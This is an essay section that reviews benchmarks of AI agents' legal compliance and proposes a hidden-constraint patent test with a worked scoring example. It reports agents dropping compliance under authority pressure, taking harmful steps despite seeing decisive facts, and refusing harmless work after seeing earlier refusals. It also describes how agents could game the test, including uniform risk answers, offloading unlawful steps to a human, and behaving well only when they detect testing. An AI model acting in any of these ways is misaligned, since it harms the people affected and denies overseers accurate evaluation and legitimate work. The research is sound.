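In *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents on 847 rules from privacy laws, the EU's AI Act and security standards. They generated 4,128 scenarios in simulated companies with working databases and file systems. An agent might have to produce a salary report while the chief executive messaged to demand it immediately. The researchers checked everything the agents did, because a finished report doesn't show whether the agent skipped a consent check or copied a whole database to get one figure.

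Zhao and colleagues found that every model they compared complied at least 94% of the time without pressure. A claim of authority lowered compliance more than any other single form of pressure, by an average of 49 percentage points. Under combined pressure from authority and urgency, Claude 3 had the highest compliance rate, 52.1%, and finished 91.4% of tasks. GPT-5 finished 98.2% of tasks under the same pressure, but its compliance rate was only 35.2%.

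Compliance also depended on how the agents divided the work. GPT-4o's compliance rate was 72.1% when it worked alone, 38.5% in a team where agents handed one another parts of the task, and 70.3% in a team whose members debated decisions first. Zhao and colleagues think agents with narrow tasks lose sight of the overall policy. The sensor company could have the same problem if one agent collected photographs, another laid out the booklet and a third sent it to the printer without seeing the record of licences.

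All these agents' instructions stated their legal and security duties in general terms, so the test measures obedience more than the ability to discover rules. Its combined score, the success rate multiplied by the compliance rate, can also be misleading. An agent that breaks every rule in the half of its tasks that it completes, and follows every rule in the half that it fails, would score 50% × 50% = 25% without completing any task lawfully. A better test would count the tasks that an agent completed lawfully.

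### Recognising a risk and acting anyway

In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models on 328 risky situations in three ways. When a question described the risk in general terms, such as deleting files without checking whether they matter, the models recognised it more than 98% of the time. When they read a record of an agent taking such a risk, they recognised it 78% of the time on average. When they were the agent, they acted safely in 13% of cases on average, and no model exceeded 26%.

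Those models were mostly from 2024, but later work has found the same gap. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. Agents running a DeepSeek model saw the page with the decisive fact in every run but still took the harmful step in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on where the fact appeared. When the fact was instead in an email that they didn't need for the task, they opened the email in at most 6% of runs. In eight of the nine runs where an agent opened it, the agent stopped before doing harm.

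Agents can fail because they never look for the laws that apply, or because they look and carry on anyway. A stricter search procedure can help only with the first problem. *AM-Bench* (2026) scores an agent's written reasoning separately from its actions to help distinguish such failures. An agent that understood the situation and still did harm probably has the wrong priorities, while one that never understood it may lack the ability. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares what a model judges right as an observer with what it does as the agent in a matching scenario. It attributes the difference to post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour.

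A separate check can reduce the second kind of failure. Tang, Li and colleagues used software to restate each situation in general terms, then had another instance of the same model review the proposed action. GPT-4o's rate of safe conduct rose from 9.1% to 72.3%, compared with 53.6% when it was given only safety instructions.

A model can also refuse without knowing what the law says. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested ten chat models on requests for help with 269 types of offence. Llama-3.1-8B withheld help in 85% of the American cases but correctly identified the legal risk in only 3%. An agent like that might refuse to print the farm photographs, but it could not tell the founder whose permission to ask for.

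### What no test has measured

As of early December 2026, no known test measured three things that a law-following agent needs to do well.

The first is calibration about rules the agent has not found. When a calibrated agent reports a 5% risk, going ahead breaks a rule about one time in twenty. Demir measured the calibration of decision models, but only for choices from a short list. Nobody has checked whether agents that report a 5% chance of a missed patent have in fact missed one about 5% of the time.

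No one has tested how agents decide whether to seek a licence, either. In Hui and colleagues' test, a free picture was always available, so an agent never had to consider whether a copyrighted one was worth paying for, whether the seller owned it, or what to do if the owner said no.

Some research has examined needless refusal, but it has not measured how often an agent with a product to launch would refuse because of a constraint that does not exist. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests more generally whether agents know when not to act. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) found that seeing earlier refusals can make an agent refuse harmless work. After seeing 20 refusals, Llama-3.1-8B refused 14.8% of ordinary tasks, up from none, although one Qwen model stayed below 1%. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) found that small models objected more to harmless requests when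 the prompt invoked legal authority.

### A test with hidden constraints

A tester could measure all three in an invented country with its own statutes, patent registry and right-holders. Models could not have memorised its laws, and the tester would know every constraint, including those the agent could not find.

The tester would decide how often constraints occur. Patents might cover 10% of products in one version of the country and 40% in another. Some patents would use ordinary words, others would use odd ones, and a few would stay secret until after the launch. The agent would receive audits of past products so it could estimate these frequencies.

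The agent would pay for each search, document and question from a fixed budget. It could launch a product, redesign it, ask someone, buy a licence or refuse. Some owners would quote a price, some would say no, some would never answer, and a few sellers would offer licences for rights they didn't own. Before acting, the agent would have to state the probability that the launch would breach a constraint it had not found.

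Each product would come in three versions:

1. A patent covers the product, and the agent's instructions mention it.
2. A patent covers the product, but the agent has to search for it.
3. No patent covers the product, although a similar-looking one covers something else.

An agent that launches the first version without a licence is ignoring a constraint it knows about. An agent that handles the first version properly but infringes in the second is not searching well enough for constraints. An agent that refuses to launch the third version is too cautious.

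The tester should also repeat the test with the same products under different rates of enforcement. In some runs the agent would learn that patent owners always sue, and in others that they never do. An AI henchman would infringe more often when owners never sue, while a law-following agent would act the same in both cases. The tester could also vary whether reading a patent increases the damages, to see whether the agent stops reading patents when it does.

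### A scoring example

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to launch each of 100 products, and 10 of them are covered by someone else's patent. A search costs $500 per product and finds nine of the ten patents. Six of those nine owners will sell a licence for $4,000, and the other three won't sell one. A lawful launch earns $10,000, and a breach costs the patent's owner $200,000. The score gives no credit for profit from a breach, and it counts a decision not to launch as needless if the agent could have launched lawfully.

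| Agent | Lawful launches | Breaches | Needless refusals | Cost of searches and licences | Total value | Stated risk of an unfound patent | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launches without searching | 90 | 10 | 0 | $0 | −$1,100,000 | 1% | 10% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 96 | $0 | $0 | 50% | 10% |
| Searches but never buys a licence | 90 | 1 | 6 | $50,000 | $650,000 | 0% | 1.1% |
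| Searches and buys licences | 96 | 1 | 0 | $74,000 | $686,000 | 1% | 1.1% |

The last two columns cover the products for which the agent found no patent. The true risk after an empty search is one in 91, or 1.1%.

A tester who counted only breaches would rank the agent that refuses everything first. Ranking by total value avoids that mistake but barely penalizes breaches that cost the owner little. If each breach cost only $50, about the price of licensing a farm photograph, the agent that never searches would come first, with $899,500 to the last agent's $885,950. The tester should therefore set a ceiling on breaches and compare value only among the agents that stay within it.

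One hundred products are too few to show that an agent's breach rate is below a 2% ceiling. With one breach in 97 launches, the last agent's true rate could be as high as 4.8%. An agent with no breaches would need 149 launches to show that it meets the ceiling, and one that breached once in every hundred would need about 600.

Testing calibration takes fewer runs, because the tester can calculate the true risk after each search instead of waiting for the outcome. The usual penalty is the squared difference between the stated and true risks, but it works badly for small risks. If the true risk is 1.1%, an agent that says 0.1% gets the same penalty as one that says 2.1%. Over a million launches, the first agent would have 10,000 more breaches than it predicted. A logarithmic score penalizes understating a small risk more than overstating it by the same amount, and the penalty is infinite if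 an agent says 0% and a breach follows.

### Scoring well without behaving well

The simplest way to game the test is to give the same answer every time. If 10% of the products in the test are covered by a patent that the agent has not found, an agent that always says "10%" is calibrated, but its answers don't distinguish riskier products from safer ones. Varying the percentage makes this trick harder. The tester should also check that the stated risk falls after a good search and barely changes after a poor one.

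An agent could also learn the habits of whoever built the test. If the hidden patents always had odd titles, the agent could find them without comparing their claims with the product, as file names may have helped agents do in Hui and colleagues' test. Different teams should therefore write the patents, and some of the final tests should use real products that specialists have audited.

Another agent might buy a licence for anything that looks relevant. This would prevent breaches, but it would waste the principal's money and reward people who sell rights that nobody needs. The tester could detect this by checking whether the agent bought licences for the products without a patent, since none of those are necessary. An agent could also leave the unlawful step to someone else, for example by preparing the booklet for the printer and asking the founder to press "send". The tester should count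 that as the agent's breach if the agent knew that a photograph in the booklet had no licence.

The hardest problem is performative compliance, where an agent behaves well only because it thinks it is being tested, and an agent could easily recognise an invented country as a test. The tester could mix invented products with the agent's real work and compare its conduct on both, but nobody would have a complete list of the constraints on the real products against which to grade the agent.
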